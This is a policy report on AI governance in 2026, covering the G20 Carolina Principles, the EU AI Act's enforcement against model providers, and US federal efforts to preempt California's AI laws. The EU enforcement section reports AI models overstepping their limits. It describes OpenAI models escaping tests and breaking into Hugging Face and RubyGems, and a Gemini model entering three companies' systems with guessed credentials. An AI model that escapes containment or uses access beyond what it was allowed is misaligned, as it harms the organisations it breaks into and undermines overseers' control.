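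Jensen Huang of Nvidia urged ministers not to regulate "hypothetical, theoretical harm". Gizmodo's *AI CEOs Try to Persuade World Leaders to Hop on Trump’s Anti-Regulation* quotes him as saying that companies should "take it upon themselves to develop the technology safely" and that the worst outcome for a country is to be left behind. Clause III.6, on the downsides of delay, reflects a milder version of this concern. Nvidia sells the chips that most AI runs on, so it profits from rapid adoption everywhere.

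Huang's distinction between real and theoretical harm is useful for setting priorities, but it is a weak guide to rules on severe risks. Waiting for evidence makes sense when a mistake is small and reversible, but less so for an AI-assisted biological attack, where the first evidence could be the disaster itself. After the July security incidents, the risk of AI systems breaking into other companies' computers was also no longer theoretical.

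Sam Altman of OpenAI called the adoption of AI "non-negotiable" and compared it to electricity. He said the company wanted enough constraints on its systems "to avoid catastrophic risks", and would otherwise respect each country's sovereignty over how people use them. That leaves OpenAI to decide which constraints are enough. A week later the company endorsed California's audit laws, so it was less hostile to regulation than the setting suggested.

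Mark Zuckerberg of Meta asked countries not to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Meta was trying to establish itself as a leader in such models. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, praised Trump's argument that public opposition to data centers is a mistake.

The clearest exception was Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who called on the G20 officials to set up safety tests for AI systems. The ministers did not include this in the Principles. The closest clause is II.3, which supports real-world testing to help a technology reach the market.

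### Which members took part

The United States did not invite South Africa, leaving 20 of the G20's 21 members, 18 of them countries. Lutnick probably meant these 20 members by "all 20 countries".

The evidence of attendance is stronger for some members than for others. Officials from China, Turkey, Germany, France, Italy and the EU attended, according to reports from Chapel Hill. Rozen reported that Canada had planned to send a delegation to argue for balancing innovation with "public trust and safety". Allen (2026), in *Lutnick to host Altman, Huang at G20 Innovation Ministerial in Chapel Hill*, reported that ministers from Japan, South Korea, Mexico, India and Saudi Arabia were due to attend, along with one from Poland, which is not a member. Britain published the outcome as an agreed text. For Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Indonesia, Russia and the African Union, the main evidence is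 Lutnick's claim that everyone agreed.

*Who Gets a Seat at the G20?* (Sunny K S, 2026) explains that the host could leave out a member because the G20 has no founding charter or permanent secretariat. The country holding the presidency organises the meetings and sends the invitations. South Africa remains a member, but it could not attend the negotiations.

The US also excluded South Africa from other meetings it hosted. In late September, South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, said it was disappointing that other G20 countries had not spoken up, according to Channel Africa's *Minister criticises G20 silence over SA’s exclusion from US meetings*. He added that South Africa would not turn up uninvited or press others to boycott. A month later, China publicly backed South Africa's place in the group after the US left the country out of a foreign ministers' meeting in Atlanta, according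 to IANS's *China backs South Africa after US leaves it out of G20 ministerial* (2026).

The ministers accurately called themselves "Ministers of the G20 who assembled in Chapel Hill". It is not quite right to say that the whole G20 endorsed the Carolina Principles, because the member that had led the group's work on AI the year before had no say in them.

### How China and Britain responded

On 1 September, a day before the ministers released the text, Kratsios announced that China had signed the Principles. China's science and technology minister, Yin Hejun, attended the meeting. Kratsios did not give reporters a copy of the document, and the Chinese embassy did not immediately respond to Reuters. The next day, Reuters listed China among the signatories and noted that it already has a broad set of AI regulations.

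In July, Chinese President Xi Jinping called for "a just and equitable system for global AI governance". He also wanted AI to be "secure and controllable", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The Carolina Principles do not create a global system, but they do not prevent one, and their language on national sovereignty protects China's domestic rules as much as any other country's. China's agreement is therefore weak evidence that it shares the American view of regulation.

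Britain's later actions matter more because it takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. The UK government published the G20 statement on 4 September. Less than three weeks later, Prime Minister Andy Burnham argued that governments rather than technology companies must make the biggest decisions about AI, according to *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (Koopman, 2026). The same day, the UK's AI minister wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026).

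Burnham told a committee of MPs on 30 November that nations should rally behind the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that he wants a G20 deal on AI in 2027. It also reported that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

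Britain has not broken with the Carolina Principles by doing this, because the ministers expressly allowed for international discussions, and losing control of an AI system could well count as a "novel consideration". But a G20 deal on human control would differ in kind from the Principles, since it would have to state what AI developers may not do. The British government has promised details of its priorities only after the Miami summit, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

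### The Paris Call, the UN and the Miami summit

Two other appeals for international action followed in November. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Paris Call deals with safety much more directly than the Carolina Principles, but it has fewer supporters and is no more binding.

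On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He had argued in July that "innovation needs guardrails", which Gizmodo contrasted with the Carolina Principles before the ministers met. Independent international oversight would go well beyond what the G20 ministers accepted in September, and the US government would probably oppose it.

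The US left South Africa off the invitation list for the leaders' summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December and added Poland, according to The Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026). In early December it was still unclear whether the leaders would endorse the Carolina Principles. Their endorsement would give the principles more political weight.

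## What EU regulators began to check under the AI Act

In September 2026, three groups of AI Act rules applied: bans on certain uses of AI, duties on providers of general-purpose models, and duties to tell people when they are dealing with AI or AI-generated content. The letters the European Commission confirmed on 1 September concerned only general-purpose models.

By 6 December, the AI Office had sent written questions to more than 30 companies and was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic to a further set of questions. It had not announced any formal proceedings or fines, and there is no public evidence that its officials inspected any company's premises.

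### The rules in force in September 2026

The oldest of these rules are eight prohibitions that took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's overview *AI Act*. They ban social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities in harmful ways. Companies may not scrape faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build facial recognition databases, and police generally may not use AI to identify people remotely in public places in real time. The AI Omnibus added a ninth ban, starting in December 2026, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, such as "nudification" apps.

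The duties on providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Every provider must document its model, give certain information to the authorities and to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

Article 55 of the AI Act places extra duties on providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. They must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models against cyberattack. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission lists the main dangers as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats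 to fundamental rights.

If a provider put a model on the market before 2 August 2025, it generally has until 2 August 2027 to comply, as the law firm WSGR explains. A company may therefore have to meet these duties for its newest model but not yet for an older one it still sells.

The transparency duties began on 2 August 2026:

- Providers of chatbots and similar systems must ensure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious.
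- Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output so that software can detect it as artificial.
- Deployers, who use an AI system in their own work, must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest.
- Deployers of systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric traits must inform the people exposed to them.

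Providers whose generative systems were already on the market on 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks.

Three kinds of authority share enforcement of the Act. The AI Office supervises all general-purpose models. It also supervises an AI system if the same company provides both the system and the model behind it, or if the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities supervise other AI systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor supervises those that EU institutions use. The AI Office therefore supervises OpenAI's ChatGPT, which runs on OpenAI's own models, while a national authority supervises a bank's chatbot built on another company's model.

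| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models released from that date |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models |
| December 2026 | Ninth prohibition; machine-readable marks for older generative systems |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties on general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
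| 2 December 2027 | Main rules on high-risk systems in sensitive areas such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Main rules on high-risk systems built into regulated products |

### What the AI Omnibus postponed, and why

The AI Omnibus delayed the main requirements for high-risk systems, as the last two rows of the table show. It moved them from August 2026 to December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who can borrow money. It moved them from August 2027 to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, such as AI safety parts in surgical robots.

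The main reason for the delay was that the supporting technical work was not ready. Harmonised standards turn a broad legal requirement into technical specifications, and a company that follows them is presumed to meet the requirement. Some products also need approval from an outside assessment body. When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it tied the new dates to the readiness of these standards and bodies (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

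When the European Commission proposed the changes, it expected them to make compliance cheaper and easier, partly by extending concessions for small businesses to another 8,250 somewhat larger companies. It also planned an EU-level regulatory sandbox from 2028.

The case for a delay is reasonable, because a company cannot easily prove that it meets a requirement when nobody has settled how to measure it. But the delay means that people assessed using these systems must wait longer for some of the Act's protections. For example, certain deployers of high-risk systems will have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using them. That duty now begins on 2 December 2027, and the Commission was still collecting comments on a draft template in November 2026, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Until then, the Act imposes no high-risk requirements on software that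 ranks job applicants' CVs, although it already bans employers from using AI to read applicants' emotions. Existing law on discrimination and data protection still applies to both uses.

### From informal talks to a fine

The AI Office's powers become more severe step by step:

| Step | What the AI Office can do | Publicly known use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical compliance dialogue | Discuss with a provider how it meets its duties | Yes, since 2025 |
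| Request for information (Article 91) | Demand documents or answers | Yes, in August and October |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model itself | None |
| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Require the provider to comply or to reduce a risk | None |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | Limit the model's availability in the EU or remove it | None |
| Fine (Article 101) | Penalise a breach, through the Commission | None |

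The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls the informal talks "a first tool of choice" and says the AI Office may use its formal powers where talks are not enough. When those powers took effect, the talks had been going on for a year, and the AI Office planned to intensify them.

The AI Office can use a request for information to obtain technical documentation, reports on a model and details of its training data. Incomplete or misleading answers can lead to a fine, even if the provider's model is safe.

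An evaluation lets officials examine the model directly instead of relying on the company's account. The AI Office can start one if the documents do not provide enough information, or if the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, formally alerts it to a systemic risk. It can ask for access through an API, the interface that lets other software use the model, or through other technical means, including the source code. The AI Office can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation, whereas under California's voluntary scheme the developer chooses and pays its own auditor.

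If the AI Office finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the provider to fix it. It may first open a structured dialogue in which the provider offers commitments. The Commission can then make those commitments binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases. Christoph thinks this can get results without years of litigation if the commitments are specific. As a specific measure, Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested restricting a model's internet access until the provider has solved its safety problems (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

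Removing a model from the EU market is the most severe corrective measure. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier raised it publicly on 11 September, when a journalist asked about the incidents involving OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). He said that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*), but he did not threaten a particular model.

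A recall would hurt a company's sales but might do little about the underlying problem. As Pandit pointed out, a provider can say that it has shut down the model and moved to a different one. A recall also does nothing about a successor still in development. Binding commitments on how a company tests its models would probably be more useful after incidents of this kind.

### The largest possible fine

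The maximum fine for a provider of general-purpose models depends on its worldwide annual turnover in the previous financial year:

Maximum fine = the larger of €15 million and 0.03 × worldwide turnover

The maximum fine is 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, 3 percent is only €3 million, so the maximum is €15 million, or 15 percent of its turnover. Descriptions that mention only the 3 percent therefore understate the risk for small providers.

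Christoph puts the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. The same formula applies to the new transparency duties, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Other EU laws allow higher percentages: 4 percent under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and 6 percent under the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms.

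The lower percentage may matter less than who imposes the fine. Under the GDPR, national authorities in 27 countries decide most cases, and critics say some are slow or understaffed. Under the AI Act, the Commission fines model providers itself, so a company cannot benefit from basing its European headquarters in a country with a lenient regulator.

### What the AI Office asked in August

The AI Office sent its "Simple request for information" letters on 24 August, 22 days after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler warns that the requests were more complex than their title suggests.

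The requests differed between companies. Some developers of the most advanced models received questions about security and safety. Separately, more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules, Euractiv reported. That figure covers only the copyright questions, and the Commission has not disclosed how many companies received the safety questions.

| | Security and safety | Copyright and training data |
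|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Some developers of the most advanced models | More than 30 companies |
| Main subjects | Protection against theft of models, outside testing, monitoring after release | Copyright compliance, public summary of training content |
| Why these companies | Commission wanted more information than it already had from earlier talks | No published summary, or no answer to informal questions |

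Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president, said the Commission's safety questions covered how developers protect their models from theft by people or AI systems, both online and in the buildings that house them. The Commission also asked how much access developers give to outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

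In October, Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel that the security questions also covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). That question relates directly to the summer's incidents. The other questions, about who can test a model and how well its developer guards it, are more routine, since any regulator responsible for systemic risk would need the answers.

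Not every leading developer received the safety questions. Virkkunen said the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them in the preceding months. A company that was left out may therefore have already given good answers, and receiving a request did not imply guilt.

The copyright questions arose because many providers had published very little or nothing of the training content summary that the AI Act requires. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the required form or had not responded to informal questions about copyright. The AI Office could choose which developers to contact without technical testing, since anyone can see whether a summary is missing.

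A published summary would give authors and publishers a starting point for checking whether a company used their work, but they would still need enough detail to tell. The summary alone would therefore not show that the company respected copyright. For a new regulator with few staff, missing documents are easy to check for first.

Companies also learned from the requests how much preparation the AI Office expected. Mätzler, whose firm acts for model providers, says the AI Office now expects companies to have worked out whether the AI Act's definitions cover their models, drafted their documentation, appointed a representative in the EU, and either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply with the same duties.

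### What signing the Code of Practice changes

The Code of Practice is a voluntary document that turns the AI Act's general duties for model providers into more detailed commitments. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the companies that signed. In May 2026, Meta was the most prominent provider that had not. (A separate code, on marking AI-generated content, had more than 180 signatories in August.)

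Companies have the same legal duties whether or not they sign the Code of Practice. Signatories can point to the code to show how they meet those duties, while other companies have to provide their own explanation. The Commission has also promised signatories more trust, and has told other providers to expect more requests for information and more detailed questions.

Signing also gives the AI Office specific commitments to check. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to reassessing risks after a serious incident, reporting cyber incidents, and adding safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. The AI Act requires providers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, but a company could argue at length about what that means. The AI Office can much more easily establish whether a company reassessed the risks after its model broke into another organisation's systems. Pandit recommended that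 regulators look at these commitments.

OpenAI and Anthropic both received formal requests in October, even though they are signatories. The Commission has not named the companies it contacted in August, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has kept its promise to treat signatories more lightly.

A harder problem is that companies mostly report on themselves. In an open letter to EU leaders in November, three policy groups (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) wrote that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them, according to Uuk. The signatories asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about, for example, computing power and test results. The AI Office can already check test results with an evaluation under Article 92, so it mainly lacks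 the staff to do so often.

### Whether officials inspected any company

The August checks were written requests, and no on-site inspection or audit under the AI Act is on public record. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to the two companies.

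The mistaken claim probably comes from loose headlines such as *More than 30 AI companies were covered*. Readers may also have assumed that AI cases work like other Commission cases, some of which involve visits, as the foreign-subsidies case against Temu did.

EU law allows on-site inspections in some AI cases, depending on whether the case concerns a model or an AI system. An AI system is a product that people use, such as a chatbot or a hiring tool.

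Articles 91 to 93 allow the AI Office to request documents, technical access and corrective measures from providers of general-purpose models, but not to enter their offices or data centers. The closest thing to an official audit of a model is an evaluation, which the AI Office could carry out from Brussels through an API.

The AI Act applies the EU's general market surveillance law, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, to AI systems. That law also covers products such as toys and electrical goods. Its Article 14 requires EU countries to give their authorities the power to make unannounced on-site inspections and to enter business premises to look for evidence. The AI Act allows authorities to make these inspections remotely where appropriate. A national authority could therefore visit a company it suspects of selling emotion-recognition software to employers.

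The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also gives the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over AI systems when the same company provides both the system and its underlying model. The Office could probably inspect premises in a case about ChatGPT as a product, but it would have to rely on technical access in a case about the underlying model. Location would also limit inspections, because many of the leading developers do most of their work in the United States, where EU officials have no authority to enter a building.

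The evidence is less complete for national authorities than for the AI Office, because there are many of them and they do not necessarily announce their visits. Uuk reports that EU countries compared their experience of market surveillance and prohibited practices at a meeting in Brussels on 18 November, so some of this work had started. An authority may have made an unpublicised visit, but that would not support the claim that the EU's first checks on AI companies were on-site audits.

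### The October requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

The first requests about specific incidents came in October. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after several cyberattacks by AI systems that had got out of control. The requests concerned the incidents the two companies had disclosed in July, including one in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

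Both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office found these insufficient, according to The Next Web. The formal demand came only after cooperation fell short, as the Commission had said it would.

A Commission spokesperson later described the questions, as Uuk reported on 24 November. The Commission wanted to know:

- how many incidents there had been;
- where they had affected the EU;
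- how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices in response;
- what the companies knew about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the cases as an EU investigation. Officials were indeed looking into what happened, but the Commission had not opened formal proceedings.

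The AI Act may also be hard to apply to the incidents, because they happened during tests and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the AI Act is "product legislation", built around the moment when a company puts something on the market. He said there is no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to a model still in testing.

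The Commission reads the law more broadly. It told Soares that the duties on advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the initial large training run. On this view, a company must assess the risk of losing control of a model while still developing it. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

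The Commission's reading fits the duties better. Some of the dangers the AI Act lists, such as loss of control, can arise before anyone sells the model, and a duty that began only on release would not cover them. But the wording of the exemption gives companies a serious defence, and a court could accept it even if that left a gap in protection.

Two facts could weaken that defence. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of the two OpenAI models in the Hugging Face incident was Sol, the company's flagship. If Sol was already on sale in the EU, the exemption for work before a model goes on the market would be hard to apply. The exemption also excludes testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI could reply that it meant the test to stay inside a closed environment, but the test had real consequences for Hugging Face.

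In a separate incident in May, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit the report the AI Act required. A missing report is easier to prove than an inadequate risk assessment. However, the incident took place before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August, which might complicate a fine.

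Google, too, said on 18 September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test, after guessing credentials that it treated as part of the exercise. Borak also lists Meta among the companies whose models were involved in hacking incidents. If the Commission decides that the AI Act covers failures during testing, the decision would affect every leading developer.

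### Whether the AI Office has enough staff

In late July, Stan reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* cites Virkkunen's reply to a member of the European Parliament, which said the whole office had more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of the safety staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The figures of 36 and 40 are probably counts of much the same group at different times.

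The unit has 36 people to question more than 30 companies, or roughly one person per company. That may be enough to read the replies, since the copyright questions call for different expertise and other staff can help. The unit looks small for evaluations, in which specialists might spend weeks testing one model while its developer prepares the next. Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the open letter, recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, more than four times the unit's reported size.

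Outside help makes up for some of this. The AI Office can draw on the Scientific Panel and has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, as lead scientific adviser. It has also opened confidential channels for complaints, for whistleblowers inside AI companies, and for businesses that build on other companies' models. Whistleblowers could be especially valuable because they may know of problems that a company's written answers leave out. But few independent experts are qualified to evaluate the most advanced models, as Christoph notes, so hiring more may be difficult even with more money.

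Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, thinks the legal powers are sufficient but the AI Office needs political backing, resources and expertise to use them. The evidence up to December mostly supports this view, because the AI Office had quickly used the power that requires the fewest staff but had not publicly used those that require more.

### Replies and possible proceedings

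OpenAI and Anthropic both replied to the October requests, and the Commission was still assessing their answers in early December. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings against the two companies could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission has published no results from the August requests, so it is unclear how many of the more than 30 companies answered in full or have since published their training summaries.

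Risto Uuk, who works on European policy at the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, called the requests "a necessary first step" but said they could not enforce the AI Act on their own. The open letter similarly urged the EU in November to go on to evaluations, market removal and fines where necessary.

But it is too early to call the AI Office slow. The closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, which began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months, and later against TikTok, AliExpress, Meta and others, but none of the cases led to a fine in the first year. If the Commission opens cases against OpenAI and Anthropic by January 2027, it will have moved at about the same speed, with a smaller staff and a less settled law. A fine would probably take much longer, especially if the companies dispute that the AI Act covers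 their tests.

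## What power Washington has over California's laws and Europe's

The Carolina Principles cannot override a California law, even though the ministers wrote that "all levels of government" should promote innovation. The principles are a ministerial statement, not federal law. Under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, state law gives way only to the Constitution itself, acts of Congress, treaties, and regulations that agencies issue under an act of Congress.

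Washington has three ways to stop a state AI law. Congress can pass an act that displaces it, a court can strike it down, or the federal government can make funding conditional on the state dropping the law. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no such act. A federal judge had struck down two California laws on election deepfakes, and federal pressure had helped weaken or stall AI bills in several other states. Washington has no legal power to displace the EU's AI Act, so it relies on trade pressure and persuasion.

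### How preemption works

Federal law can displace, or preempt, state law. Congress can preempt state law expressly by saying so in an act. Courts can also infer preemption if a company cannot obey both laws, if the state law obstructs what Congress wanted to achieve, or if Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it left no room for state law.

Suppose Congress required AI developers to report serious incidents to a federal office within 72 hours and did not mention the states. California's SB 53, which generally gives developers 15 days to report to the state, would probably survive, because a company could send both reports. If the act also barred states from requiring such reports, California's reporting requirement would end when the act took effect.

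Without a federal AI act, a state AI law has little federal law to conflict with. The law firm Manatt explains in *The Coming AI Preemption War* that executive orders do not preempt state law on their own, so the administration is relying on legal theories that are "fragile or untested in application". Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, also wrote on social media that an executive order "doesn't/can't preempt state legislative action," according to Government Technology.

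### The Senate's 99–1 vote

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to halt state AI laws through the budget act known as the One Big Beautiful Bill. According to Senator Maria Cantwell's *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, a revised version offered $500 million in new money for BEAD, the federal program that helps states extend high-speed internet. States that received BEAD money would have had to give up regulating AI and automated decisions for ten years.

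The new money was only 1.2 percent of the program's $42.45 billion. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, argued that the condition could also come to apply to the rest, because the government could withdraw money it had already committed and attach the moratorium when it recommitted it. Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, disputed how far the condition reached.

The Senate removed the moratorium in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1 (Dunne, *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, 2026). A later attempt to add a limit on state AI laws to the annual defense bill also failed, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation* (2026).

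Congress almost certainly has the power to preempt state AI laws, because the Constitution lets it regulate interstate commerce, but it has lacked the votes. The Senate rejected the moratorium 99–1, though some of the senators who opposed it may accept another form of preemption. The moratorium would have stopped state laws without replacing them with federal rules, and a bill that combined preemption with federal safety duties could attract more support.

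### The executive order of December 2025

After the moratorium failed, President Trump issued Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for "a minimally burdensome national standard" and directs several agencies to act against state laws until one exists.

| What the order requires | Main legal limit |
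|---|---|
| An AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department, to challenge state AI laws in court | A judge decides, one law at a time |
| A Commerce Department list of "onerous" state AI laws | The list has no legal force of its own |
| Limits on broadband money, and possibly other grants, for states with such laws | Congress controls federal spending |
| A Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proceeding on a federal disclosure standard for AI models | The FCC's powers concern communications |
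| A Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy statement on state laws that alter "truthful outputs" | A policy statement is not a binding rule |

According to Mondaq's *Executive Order on AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations*, an FCC standard for AI reporting would need a clear link to communications services and would preempt only state rules that actually conflicted with it.

The order's broadband restriction applies to states whose laws are on the Commerce Department's list, and the FCC's 90-day deadline starts only when the department publishes that list. The list was due on 11 March 2026, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department had not published it by the time Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) appeared in a May newsletter. The task force can sue over any state law it considers unlawful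 without waiting for the list.

Under Trump's order, the legislation his advisers were to draft could not propose preempting otherwise lawful state rules on child safety or on a state's own purchase and use of AI, or most of those on data centers. This exemption applies only to the proposed legislation, so the task force could still challenge a child-safety law in court.

### Conditions on federal money

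The White House had suggested using federal money this way before the order. Its July 2025 AI action plan said that states with burdensome AI rules should not receive AI-related funding, but that Washington should not interfere with "prudent laws", according to Pinsent Masons' *America charts ‘fundamentally divergent path’ from EU on AI*.

The order targets BEAD's "non-deployment" funds, the money left after a state has paid to build its networks. POTs and PANs' *BEAD Non-deployment Complications* reports that these funds grew to more than $20 billion, almost half the program, because the administration had cut construction spending. Agencies must also consider whether to attach conditions to their discretionary grants. A state that already has an AI law might then have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce that law while it receives the grant.

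Conditions on federal grants are common and often lawful, but the Supreme Court requires them to be unambiguous, related to the purpose of the money, and not so severe that a state has no real choice. The conditions in this order have two weaknesses. Legal experts told Axios that the power to allocate funds belongs to Congress, which had just rejected a similar condition. The link between internet cables and AI safety rules is also weak. The order bases it on the claim that conflicting state rules threaten AI applications that need fast networks.

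A threat can influence legislators even if a court would eventually reject it. In Missouri, opponents of a broad AI liability bill pointed to the possible loss of $900 million in broadband money, according to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*. Bills on frontier models in Nebraska, Florida and Utah stalled or changed after federal pressure. Dunne writes that Colorado and Texas also narrowed or withdrew AI legislation, but notes that the order did not stop California, New York or Illinois.

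It is hard to say how much effect the funding threat had by itself, because these states differ in party as well as in their need for money. Most of those that gave way have Republican governors and legislatures, which had political reasons to listen to the White House, while Democrats govern the three that did not.

### What the White House wants Congress to preempt

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 20 March, contains the legislative recommendations that the order had called for. The administration wants Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". States could still enforce general laws against fraud and laws protecting consumers and children, decide where data centers go, and set rules for their own use of AI. But they would lose power in three areas:

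- They could not regulate AI development, which the White House considers "inherently interstate" and tied to foreign policy and national security.
- They could not unduly burden people's use of AI for something that would be lawful without AI.
- They could not penalise developers for unlawful acts that third parties commit with their models.

The framework is a proposal and changes no state law. If Congress enacted it as written, California's laws would probably fare very differently:

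| California law | Relevant part of the framework | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, on safety frameworks and incident reports | No state regulation of AI development | Most at risk |
| SB 947, on dismissal by software | No undue burden on lawful activity because it uses AI | At risk for private employers |
| SB 1119, on companion chatbots and children | States keep "generally applicable" child-protection laws | Uncertain, because SB 1119 applies only to chatbots |
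| SB 1111, on digital replicas | States keep general laws on fraud and consumer protection | Fairly safe, unless Congress passes its own law on replicas |

SB 947 shows how much would depend on the word "unduly". A California manager can usually dismiss someone on a hunch without a second person's review, but needs a review when relying primarily on software. An employer could argue that this requirement burdens only AI. California could answer that a short review is a reasonable burden when someone's job is at stake.

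The White House also wants Congress to make AI services check ages and reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm if minors are likely to use them. But it wants no new federal body to write AI rules, and it wants Congress to avoid "open-ended liability", a position that could be used to argue against the right of families to sue under SB 1119.

### California's AI laws in court

Courts had already considered several California laws on AI and algorithms before Newsom signed the 2026 bills.

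| Law | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AB 2655 | Online platforms must remove election deepfakes | Struck down in August 2025; state appealed |
| AB 2839 | People may not share certain deceptive election content | Struck down in August 2025 |
| AB 2013 | Developers must publish a summary of their training data | Judge refused to block it in March 2026; xAI appealed |
| SB 976 | Platforms must limit personalised feeds for minors | Judge refused to block it in August 2026 |

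Only the first of these rulings rests on preemption. Judge John Mendez held that AB 2655 "violates and is preempted by Section 230", in an order quoted in Security Boulevard's *Red Pilling of Politics* (2025). Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. A federal law written long before deepfakes existed can therefore override a new AI law if the two overlap. California appealed in September 2025, and the parties were still filing briefs in March 2026, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* from HLLI, a legal group that represents some of the challengers.

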